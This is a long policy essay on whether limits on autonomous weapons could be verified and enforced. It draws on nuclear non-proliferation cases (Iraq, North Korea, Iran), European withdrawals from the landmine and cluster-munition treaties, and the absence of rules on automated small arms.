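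Gubrud and Altmann (2013) support a ban but call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. They wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons.

Even if inspectors were allowed to read a drone's code, they would have to confirm that the drone actually runs that code. They would also have to understand it, which is difficult because target-recognition software usually contains a neural network, a large set of numbers that even its designers can't read like ordinary instructions. Fujimoto and Benz report that methods for interpreting such networks do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. The inspectors' conclusions would also be valid only until the next software update, which might come soon after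 the inspection.

The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material doesn't transfer to autonomous weapons either. It works because nobody can copy plutonium, so a kilogram that leaves one store has to turn up somewhere else, whereas an army can copy a program onto ten thousand drones and still have the original. Autonomous weapons also have no natural equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb. Negotiators could decide that 500 autonomous drones matter and 50 don't, but that threshold would be a political choice, not one based on physics.

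Secrecy is another obstacle to verification. The code and training data of a tank-hunting munition would show which vehicles it recognises, under what conditions it makes mistakes and how it responds to jamming. An enemy could use this information to make the weapon much less useful, and a competitor could use it to copy the weapon.

Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, raised this issue on 4 September 2026, shortly before the expert group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said for the record that the report should not be taken to oblige any state to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This was mainly a precaution, because the group was drafting rules on the use of weapons rather than an inspection system. But it suggests how a drone-exporting government would respond to a treaty that provided for inspections.

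### Transparency against security

Governments were hiding things from inspectors long before weapons contained software, and Coe and Vaynman think this secrecy is the main reason arms control is so rare. They argue that states have an obvious motive to cheat on an agreement if nobody checks. But a state can always prove it is complying by opening its territory to inspectors, so the question is why states so often refuse.

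Their answer is a mathematical model with two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In the basic version, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit that the deal creates and that cheating would destroy. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the discount on later benefits. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. The deal therefore requires a minimum level of transparency, and the rival needs a better chance of detecting the weapon if it is quick to build or very powerful.

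The amount of inspection also has a maximum, because inspectors learn things unrelated to the treaty. If they learn enough to help their own state win a war, that state may prefer to attack or build up its forces rather than keep the deal. Where the minimum is higher than the maximum, no amount of inspection satisfies both states, even though both would gain from an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman test this against three periods. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The United States wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that had hidden the programmes. That service also guarded Saddam. The US government was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

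Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, since spies could easily count ships that took years to build. They reached no agreement on limiting armies and air forces, where checking compliance would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had, which a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

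Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute that success to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles. They credit the INF Treaty to the less intrusive inspections its negotiators devised.

There is strong archival evidence that officials worried about this trade-off, but it is harder to show that it decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without it Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This conclusion assumes that Washington would have settled for disarmament and given up on removing Saddam. They also note that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how much was at stake in their cases, but not how much of the spending better inspections would have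 prevented.

Under this model, limits on autonomous weapons look hard to verify. An army could add the forbidden feature quickly, so verification would require a lot of transparency, but the code contains so many secrets that states could accept only a little. A deal could still be possible if the stakes were small enough. In the 1930s the British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, because small breaches didn't matter. Similarly, a hidden stock of a few hundred autonomous drones might not matter much to a great power, but a hidden autonomous mode in every drone its rival owns certainly would.

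### Which technologies states have managed to control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts technologies by the same trade-off. The first criterion is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, since inspectors who examine a widespread technology will learn about much else besides. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both criteria, which produced 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

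| | Few, specialised uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970 | Manageable, through spying or restricted inspections. 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Manageable, through intrusive inspections. 6 cases, including nuclear technology | "Dead zone". 5 cases: drones since 2006, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970 |

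A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to look inside. But nuclear plants are usually isolated from the rest of a country's forces and industry, so inspectors learn little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not raise any wider military risk, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

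Civilian spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons over time. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspecting satellites could expose sensitive information.

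Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because nobody can verify compliance. They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too.

Vaynman and Volpe use only two ratings, high and low, and cover only five cases. There may also be no drone treaty simply because few governments have wanted one. Nor does their scheme fit autonomous weapons neatly. Their observer has to tell a military drone from a civilian one, but an inspector looking for autonomy has to tell one military drone from another, which is even harder. To get around this, they suggest regulating what states do with a technology rather than what they have. Observers would then watch for effects instead of inspecting equipment, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

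### Recording human decisions

Gubrud and Altmann had already designed a system on these lines. Their convention would require a person to select each target and decide on each attack, and states would keep evidence that somebody had done so. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The control console records what the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
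2. The army keeps this record. A sealed device on the console, which they call a "glass box" because its design is public, stores the time and a "hash" of the record. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file.
3. The console's box sends the time and hash to a second box on the weapon, which logs when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time. To anyone else they are gibberish.
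5. If there is good evidence that a weapon chose its own target, the organisation asks the army for the record of that attack. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record, and the two times show whether the command came before the shot.

This has the same advantage as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Inspectors learn whether the army followed the rule and almost nothing else, and the source code stays secret.

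This scheme has practical problems. A loitering munition destroys itself and its box when it hits the target, leaving only the console's half of the evidence. The organisation would have to register every remotely operated weapon and inspect the boxes periodically, which is realistic for a few hundred large drones but not for the million or more small ones that Ukraine buys in a year. Armies would also have to let inspectors in during a war, when the records would matter most.

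A record of a command also doesn't prove that the operator made a considered decision, since the operator may have approved whatever the software proposed. To address this, Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. That would rule out much of the targeting software that armies now use. In a September statement, Turkey rejected even a weaker reading of the expert group's text, insisting that the text's references to human control do not require constant, direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

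The scheme has a more basic limitation for a non-proliferation treaty, because it only checks how a state used a weapon it admits to having. It could support rules on use, but it would not reveal who has autonomous weapons.

### Investigating after an attack

Investigators could also examine the wreckage, interview witnesses and demand records after a suspicious attack. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions provide for inquiries into suspected violations, and Gubrud and Altmann note that an independent monitor run by non-governmental organisations fills many of the gaps. A similar system for autonomous weapons would not require access to factories in peacetime.

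A case from Libya shows how difficult such an inquiry can be. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish whether any of them had chosen a target by itself, which is still disputed. Investigators in Ukraine have often identified a drone's maker from its wreckage, but wreckage usually doesn't show who or what picked the target. A surviving memory chip might show this if it held a log that investigators could read.

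States may also be reluctant to request inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of another, but Scher notes that no party has ever done so.

Testing may be easier to observe than a single attack. Gubrud and Altmann expect that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, which a state would struggle to hide. That is plausible for a large swarm built to attack warships, but less so for a guidance module on a small drone, because an army at war can test the module at the front.

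### Limiting what inspectors can see

If software is impossible to inspect, a treaty could control the hardware instead. Gubrud and Altmann think a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to verify, since an inspector can see whether there is room for a person inside. But it would also ban the Reaper and every other remotely piloted armed drone, which no major military power would accept. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar idea for the 1920s, when the great powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all mechanised vehicles, but would have had to give up civilian cars and tractors.

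A cap on numbers would be easier to verify than a limit on autonomy, because inspectors would not need to examine software. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and inspectors checked the totals under rules that restricted where they could go and for how long. A similar treaty could limit each country's large armed drones, whether or not they were autonomous. This would also cap the number of large autonomous drones, whatever changes a country made to the software. Inspectors could count aircraft with serial numbers much as IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies.

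However, the cap would not address autonomy itself, and states would have to count even drones that always have a pilot. It would also be useless for small drones, which inspectors would find hardest to count because they are so numerous and so similar to commercial models. These are the weapons that armed groups are most likely to get.

### Exchanging information, and better tools

The confidence-building measures that Fujimoto and Benz prefer for now require no inspectors, but they wouldn't show that a country was obeying a limit. Armed forces could describe how they test autonomous weapons, announce large exercises in advance or agree on whom to call when a drone does something unexpected. The last may be the most useful. Fujimoto and Benz warn that if an AI system causes an accident that looks like an attack, its owner may be unable to explain what went wrong or promise that it won't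 happen again. A hotline might gain some time, though it wouldn't supply the explanation.

They also want AI researchers to help develop ways of checking compliance with limits. Researchers would look for agreements on which parts of a system, such as its code, training data or logs, a state could share without giving away secrets. Other work would involve monitoring the computing power used for military AI, on the hypothesis that computing power is more closely related to risk in military AI than in AI generally. Researchers would also study how rivals can cooperate and how to detect a gradual loss of human control before it goes too far.

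This is a research plan and does not report results. Monitoring computing power might help with the large systems that advise commanders, but it looks unpromising for drones, because a developer can use fairly ordinary equipment to train software that recognises tanks.

Scher's proposal for verifying restrictions on AI research may be more relevant. An AI program would read a developer's confidential code and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. In principle this could do for software what the neutron detector did for missiles. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would need to know that the program had reviewed the right code every time, and that nobody had tricked it. For a weapon, they would also need to know that the army had installed that code and no other. Both sides would have to trust the reviewing program, and neither is likely to accept one written by the other.

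### A ban without inspectors

States could also do without verification, as they did in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It bans biological weapons completely but has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a verification protocol with declarations and visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets, another example of the conflict between transparency and security. The parties also promised to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many do not. Fujimoto and Benz blame the failure to agree on verification on the variety of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread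 of research skills and the dual-use nature of most biological research. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows how badly an unverified ban can fail. Even so, no government now openly claims a right to have such weapons, partly because of the Biological Weapons Convention. Gubrud and Altmann list other rules that states regularly respect without verification, including the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers.

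These examples are encouraging for a ban on a weapon that armies can easily do without. Germs are slow, hard to aim and dangerous to the side that uses them. Autonomous drones are useful in ordinary fighting, so states would be more tempted to cheat, and their rivals would trust their promises less.

A lack of inspectors would weaken a non-proliferation treaty more than a ban. A ban requires every state to give up the same weapon, while a treaty modelled on the NPT would let some states legally keep autonomous weapons. Without inspectors, the states that agreed to forgo them could not know whether their neighbours had secretly installed the software.

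## Enforcement and withdrawal

The NPT contains no penalties. The statute of the IAEA, which is older than the treaty, sets out the first steps after a violation. If inspectors conclude that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the director general reports this to the agency's board of 35 governments. If the board finds the state in non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct the violation and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The agency can do little more than withdraw technical help and suspend the state's membership rights.

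The UN Security Council can demand cooperation, impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, or authorise force. Each of these requires nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. The five countries with a veto are the same five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty's most privileged members decide whether to punish the others. A government with an ally among the five can expect at least a delay. The Council has never expressly authorised force against a country for breaking the NPT.

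### North Korea and Article X

Under Article X, a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give three months' notice and describe the events, but nobody has to accept the description, and the treaty gives the Security Council no power to refuse a withdrawal.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and, in March 1993, gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. The UN Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to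 freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and on 10 January 2003 announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many governments rejected this reasoning, but the NPT's members have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a party.

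The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. By the end of 2017 North Korea had tested six devices and the sanctions were severe, but they have since weakened. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed additional sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that Russia used North Korean-made cluster munitions in Ukraine in 2025, although Russia had voted for the resolutions that forbid North Korea to export arms.

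Inspectors caught North Korea's violation early, while it was still a member, but enforcement then failed. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and North Korean artillery within range of Seoul made an attack very dangerous even before the North had a bomb. In 2009 the Security Council tried to discourage withdrawal. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing, and encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment from a country that ends its inspections. No state has withdrawn since, so it is hard to know whether either measure would make a difference.

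### Iran

Iran has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An opposition group exposed a hidden enrichment plant there in 2002, the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted most of those sanctions and included an unusual way around the veto, known as "snapback". If one of the deal's participants complained of serious non-performance by Iran, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China could not veto their return, but they refused to recognise the sanctions,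 and snapback had no means of making unwilling governments apply them.

By then Israel and the United States had already attacked Iran without the Council's authorisation. Israel struck on 13 June 2025, the day after the board again found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States joined in later. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium, and by mid-November 2026 the IAEA had not checked it for about seventeen months. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a further enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

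The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In November Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed under the threat of further attacks, but reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume them when conditions allowed. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that nothing technical prevented the inspectors from returning, and accused Iran of "stonewalling".

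Iran's complaint has some merit, since two nuclear-armed states bombed sites under international inspection. Tehran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. A government that expects to be bombed has a reason not to reveal where its uranium is. But Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, long before the strikes, so the attacks do not explain all of the inspectors' lost access.

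Supporters of the strikes on Iran can point to the ruined plants, and critics can point to the missing uranium. Other governments may also compare Iran with North Korea, which left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked. Iran stayed in the treaty, stopped short of a bomb and was attacked twice. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea's artillery and its alliance with China also helped deter an attack. Still, a government that had already started to cheat might conclude that it is most at risk when it is partway to a bomb.

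### How fast could a state break out?

Breakout means moving quickly from compliance to having the forbidden weapon. For nuclear weapons, analysts usually measure the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to lengthen that time from two or three months to at least a year, so that other governments could notice a breakout and respond.

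A state can do much of this work in advance. When Iran's stock was last verified, it included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is enough for ten bombs at the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kg each, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave Associated Press the same number. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes well over nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90%. With working centrifuges, Iran could finish enriching enough for a first bomb in days or weeks. It would then have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working device. Estimates of how long that would take range from a few months to more than a year.

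An army whose drones wait for an operator's approval may need only a software update to make them fully autonomous. Its programmers could write the update in peacetime, test it in simulation and store it. Installing it on drones at a base might take hours or days. The army would not need a new factory or any unusual purchases, so outsiders would have little to notice.

This is close to the fastest case. Soldiers who had never trained with the autonomous mode would make more mistakes with it, perhaps including attacks on their own vehicles, and commanders might not trust it. A drone without suitable sensors or enough computing power would also need new hardware. But if an army was losing and jamming had already cut its operators off from their drones, it might switch the mode on before it worked well.

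The nuclear enforcement procedure is much too slow for autonomous weapons. Fifteen months passed between the 2005 finding against Iran and the first sanctions, and more than three and a half years between North Korea's second referral and the sanctions of 2006. Seismometers in many countries also recorded North Korea's test, so nobody could dispute before the Security Council that it had happened. The first use of an autonomous mode would probably look like any other drone strike, and an army could restore the old software before an inspector arrived.

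One advantage of fast breakout is that the other side can copy it. If both armies own similar drones and have the software ready, a government that cheats may keep its lead for only a few days after its rival finds out, because the rival can respond without waiting for the Security Council. This threat might deter cheating between well-matched powers, but each would have to keep the forbidden software in reserve, and small countries without such drones would get no protection.

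### When does cheating pay?

A simple repeated game, invented here purely as an illustration, shows how the speed of detection and the size of the penalty work together. A state that cheats gains g per year for t years, until others detect it. From then on it loses b per year for good. The discount factor d measures its patience: at d = 0.9, the government values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit today. Adding up the years gives

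total gain = g(1 − d^t) / (1 − d)

total loss = b × d^t / (1 − d)

The state complies if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

d^t ≥ g / (g + b)

The table gives the latest moment at which detection would still deter the state.

| Assumptions | Detection must come within |
|---|---|
| d = 0.9, yearly gain equals yearly loss (g = b) | About 6.6 years |
| d = 0.9, yearly gain is three times the loss (g = 3b) | About 2.7 years |
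| d = 0.9, g = b, but the penalty lasts only five years | About 3.3 years |
| d = 0.5, g = b | 1 year |

The third row resembles what happens when sanctions erode, as they have for North Korea. If the states imposing sanctions lose interest after five years, the useful detection time is halved, which is a large loss. The last row describes a government that heavily discounts the future, perhaps because it doubts it will stay in power.

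For autonomous weapons, the detection time t is the hardest variable to keep low, because a hidden software mode might stay secret until a war. If detection took 20 years and the yearly discount factor d were 0.9, the yearly penalty would have to be more than seven times the yearly gain. Few governments would impose that on an important trading partner over a drone's software settings.

The model assumes that punishment always follows detection, although a veto may prevent it, and that inspectors never accuse an innocent state. It omits the rival's own decision to cheat and reasons to comply other than penalties, such as a government's respect for its own law or its soldiers' reluctance to use the weapon.

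Most importantly, the model leaves out war. It spreads gains and losses evenly over the years, but a government facing invasion may care about only one event. If it believes the forbidden weapon could prevent defeat, sanctions that begin five years later will hardly affect its decision at any realistic value of b, because without the weapon there might be no independent state left to sanction.

### Leaving the mine and cluster munition treaties

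Recent events in Europe have tested how bans hold up under that kind of fear. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines completely. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Withdrawal takes six months, so the Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

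All five withdrawing states gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as the reason. Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the decision also followed American suggestions that the United States might attach conditions to its NATO defence commitments. This fits the history of the NPT, where alliance guarantees made it easier for threatened states to forgo nuclear weapons.

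Having left the Mine Ban Treaty, Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Finland intends to acquire one million of them, according to *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026), an article for a group that campaigns against explosive violence. Finland had destroyed about that many after joining the treaty in 2012.

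Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, if a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. The NPT has no such rule. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" (quoted in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). The other members replied in December that the treaty does not allow suspension. Its parties promise never to use these mines "under any circumstances", and a right to suspend that promise during a war would largely defeat it. UN News (2025) reported indications of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones.

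Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the government notified the UN that September, according to Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that helps survivors of these weapons. When the withdrawal took effect in March 2025, the ICRC called it unprecedented, because no state had ever left a global humanitarian treaty. The convention's draft *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026) expresses concern that the withdrawal could set a precedent. The five departures from the mine treaty seem to support this, but they may simply have had the same cause as Lithuania's withdrawal. Within weeks of that withdrawal, Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the mine treaty, and all of them were reacting to Russia.

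Membership in the bans on landmines and cluster munitions looks reassuringly high. The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently. The cluster munitions convention has 112 members, after losing Lithuania and gaining Vanuatu. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed case of a member using, producing or transferring cluster munitions after joining. If bans worked only while no country cared about having the weapon, one would expect at least a few violations among so many members.

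But most of those countries do not expect an invasion. A fairer sample is the eight members of the Mine Ban Treaty that had a land border with Russia at the start of 2025. Five of them have left, and Ukraine claims to have suspended its obligations. Only Norway and Belarus have done neither, and Belarus is Russia's ally. Norway, a NATO member that borders Russia in the Arctic, is the better counterexample.

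Eight countries facing one aggressor are too few to establish a general rule, but their case suggests that the states that feel most threatened may leave a ban on a useful weapon even after it has held for decades. Autonomous drones are probably more useful to such states than mines are, and Russia would be unlikely to accept limits on its own drones.

The mine treaty at least made leaving slow and public. Finland had to give six months' notice, which warned Russia and everyone else, and it must now pay to replace the mines it destroyed. A country leaving a treaty on autonomous weapons could prepare the software during its notice period and install it on its drones the day the treaty stopped applying. Negotiators could require two years' notice, but a country that had been allowed to keep its drones would still have almost nothing to rebuild.

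## Why automated small arms have no treaty

Several international agreements cover small arms, such as pistols and rifles, and light weapons, such as heavy machine guns, but none has a rule on guns that aim or fire automatically. Finland had to leave a treaty before it could make anti-personnel mines again, but it would not have to leave one to install machine guns that fire by themselves on its border.

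### What the guns do and who fires them

A shooter has to find a target, aim, time the shot and decide to fire. Companies already sell equipment that does the first three.

| System | What it automates | Who fires |
|---|---|---|
| CROWS, a remote weapon station on US Army vehicles | Steadies the gun and corrects the aim for distance | A gunner inside the vehicle, using a joystick |
| SMASH, an Israeli rifle sight | Tracks the target and times the shot | A soldier picks the target and holds the trigger, and the sight releases the shot |
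| Sentry Tech, Israeli gun towers on the Gaza border | Points the gun where sensors detect movement | An operator in a control room |
| SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun | Detects and tracks people | A soldier, according to its maker |
| Super aEgis II, a larger South Korean sentry gun | Detects, tracks and aims at people | An operator, though the original version could fire by itself |
| Songar, a Turkish drone with a machine gun | Keeps the drone and gun steady | A remote operator |

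The SGR-A1 sentry gun is the best-known and most disputed example. Samsung Techwin developed it for the border with North Korea. It has cameras that pick out people and a loudspeaker that can demand a password. Early press reports described an automatic firing mode. The company told reporters in 2010 that the gun could watch automatically but could not fire at a person by itself.

DoDAAM, which makes the Super aEgis II, has been more open. Its engineers said in 2015 that they had built the gun to fire automatically, and that they added safeguards because customers asked for them. An operator now has to enter a password and then give the command to shoot.

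Computerised sights leave the choice of target to the shooter, so they are not autonomous weapons. They also have civilian uses. In 2013 the Texas company TrackingPoint began selling hunters a rifle that fires only when the barrel lines up with a point the shooter has marked.

Guns on robots and drones mostly work by remote control, but software can do a lot of the shooting. According to a 2021 *New York Times* report, Israeli agents killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun on a parked pickup truck. The operator was more than 1,000 miles away, and software adjusted the aim to compensate for the signal delay and the truck's shaking.

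### Four agreements on small arms

In 2001 UN members adopted the Programme of Action on the illicit trade in small arms and light weapons. They promised to control the production and export of these weapons, keep stockpiles secure and cooperate against smuggling. SEESAC (2026), a UN-backed arms control office in south-eastern Europe, describes the programme as politically binding, which means that governments have made a political commitment to follow it but have no treaty obligation to do so.

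The International Tracing Instrument of 2005 is also only a political commitment. It calls for every weapon to carry its maker's name, country of manufacture and serial number, so that police can trace a seized gun back to the point where it entered the illegal market. Nicolin, Domit and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological Developments in Small Arms* that the main serial number usually goes on the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. A motorised mount or an aiming computer does not need a serial number.

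The Firearms Protocol, also from 2001, is a binding treaty that supplements the UN convention against organised crime. Its parties must make it a crime to manufacture or traffic guns illegally, or to remove their markings. It exempts sales between governments, which is probably how many sentry guns are bought.

The Arms Trade Treaty is binding too, and comes closest to controlling the spread of weapons. It covers eight categories, from battle tanks to small arms and light weapons. A government must refuse an export if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise it must assess the risks, including serious violations of humanitarian law, and refuse if they are "overriding". The treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). The United States signed it but announced in 2019 that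 it would not join.

None of the four agreements limits which guns an army may own or requires a person to pull the trigger. The Arms Trade Treaty applies only when weapons cross a border, so a country is free to build sentry guns for its own use.

### New technology at the 2026 meetings

In 2024 the countries in the Programme of Action set up an expert group on new technology in small arms, which first met in New York on 4 and 5 June 2026. Its mandate lists polymer, modular and 3D-printed weapons, all of which complicate tracing. Markings on plastic are easy to remove, a modular rifle can end up with several serial numbers, and a gun printed at home may have none.

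The expert group discussed artificial intelligence as a tool for the police. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the closing meeting, the group's chair mentions software that spots hidden weapons at transit and postal hubs, and training to use AI to detect small arms. He does not mention guns that use AI to fire. Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026), by a volunteer who attended, calls it surprising that delegates hardly discussed AI or drones all week.

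Campaigners had focused on the same problems. IANSA's *Emerging Technologies Affecting Small Arms and Light Weapons Controls* (2026), a factsheet from a network of groups that work against gun violence, covers fingerprint locks that let only an authorised person use a gun, but not electronics that fire a gun without anyone at the trigger.

The arguments at the June meeting were about other issues. The United States objected to wording on gender, foreign assistance and technology transfer, and Iran objected to passages on smuggling by sea. Both asked for separate votes on the paragraphs they opposed, but the meeting refused by 94 votes to 3, with 24 abstentions. It then adopted the whole document by 128 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The expert group will meet again in 2028 and has until 2030 to agree on recommendations.

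The parties to the Arms Trade Treaty came slightly closer to the subject. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) records that some delegations at a working group in March raised the challenges of AI and the blurring of civilian and military technology. Others warned against focusing too much on new technology when ordinary small arms and their parts were still the priority for many countries. Britain also reported on a review of the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary record of arms sales whose categories the treaty draws on. The reviewing experts had reaffirmed that a weapon belongs in its category whether or not it has a crew.

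The treaty's annual conference in Geneva in August did not address automation. It asked for more talks on the treaty's scope and on national control lists, which set out the goods that need an export licence. The campaign coalition Control Arms (2026) had warned that calling only for "continued dialogue" would leave the working group without direction. It wanted concrete ways to fill gaps in the weapons covered.

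### Why the gap exists

One explanation is that ordinary guns have no non-proliferation treaty that states could extend to automated ones. The nearest attempt was in 2001, when many governments wanted the Programme of Action to stop arms transfers to groups outside state control. The United States refused, arguing that such a rule would prevent anyone from helping an oppressed group defend itself against a genocidal government. Distinguishing between governments and armed groups was thus too contentious even for rifles, though it looks like the easiest distinction to make for autonomous weapons. But states can regulate one type of weapon without limiting the broader category, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons but not other military lasers.

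The number of guns is another obstacle. Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings*, from a research centre in Geneva, estimates that there were just over a billion in 2017:

| Holder | Firearms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 857 million | 85% |
| Armed forces | 133 million | 13% |
| Police | 23 million | 2% |

The total is probably higher now. The world's stock grows every year, with 13 million new guns a year for the American market alone, Nicolas Florquin of the Small Arms Survey told the Swiss broadcaster RTS, according to Swissinfo. Legal trade is growing too. The Small Arms Survey's *Global update* puts reported exports at $9.2 billion in 2024, up 86% since 2019, or roughly 65% after inflation.

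Governments could count sentry guns, which are far rarer than ordinary guns. But a treaty that restricted only complete sentry guns would be easy to evade, because a seller could supply the automatic mount and let the buyer add a machine gun. Almost any of the world's billion guns could go into such a mount, and inspectors could never account for them all as they do for plutonium.

Gun owners and governments also point to lawful uses of guns, including hunting, sport, policing and self-defence. American gun groups watch the UN talks closely. Shooting News Weekly's *‘We Have Lawyers’*, an opinion article addressed partly to members of the National Rifle Association, describes the new expert group as a way to impose international standards on gun makers and criticises the exclusion of industry representatives from its sessions. Diplomats who want a rule on automated guns have reason to keep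 it out of that dispute.

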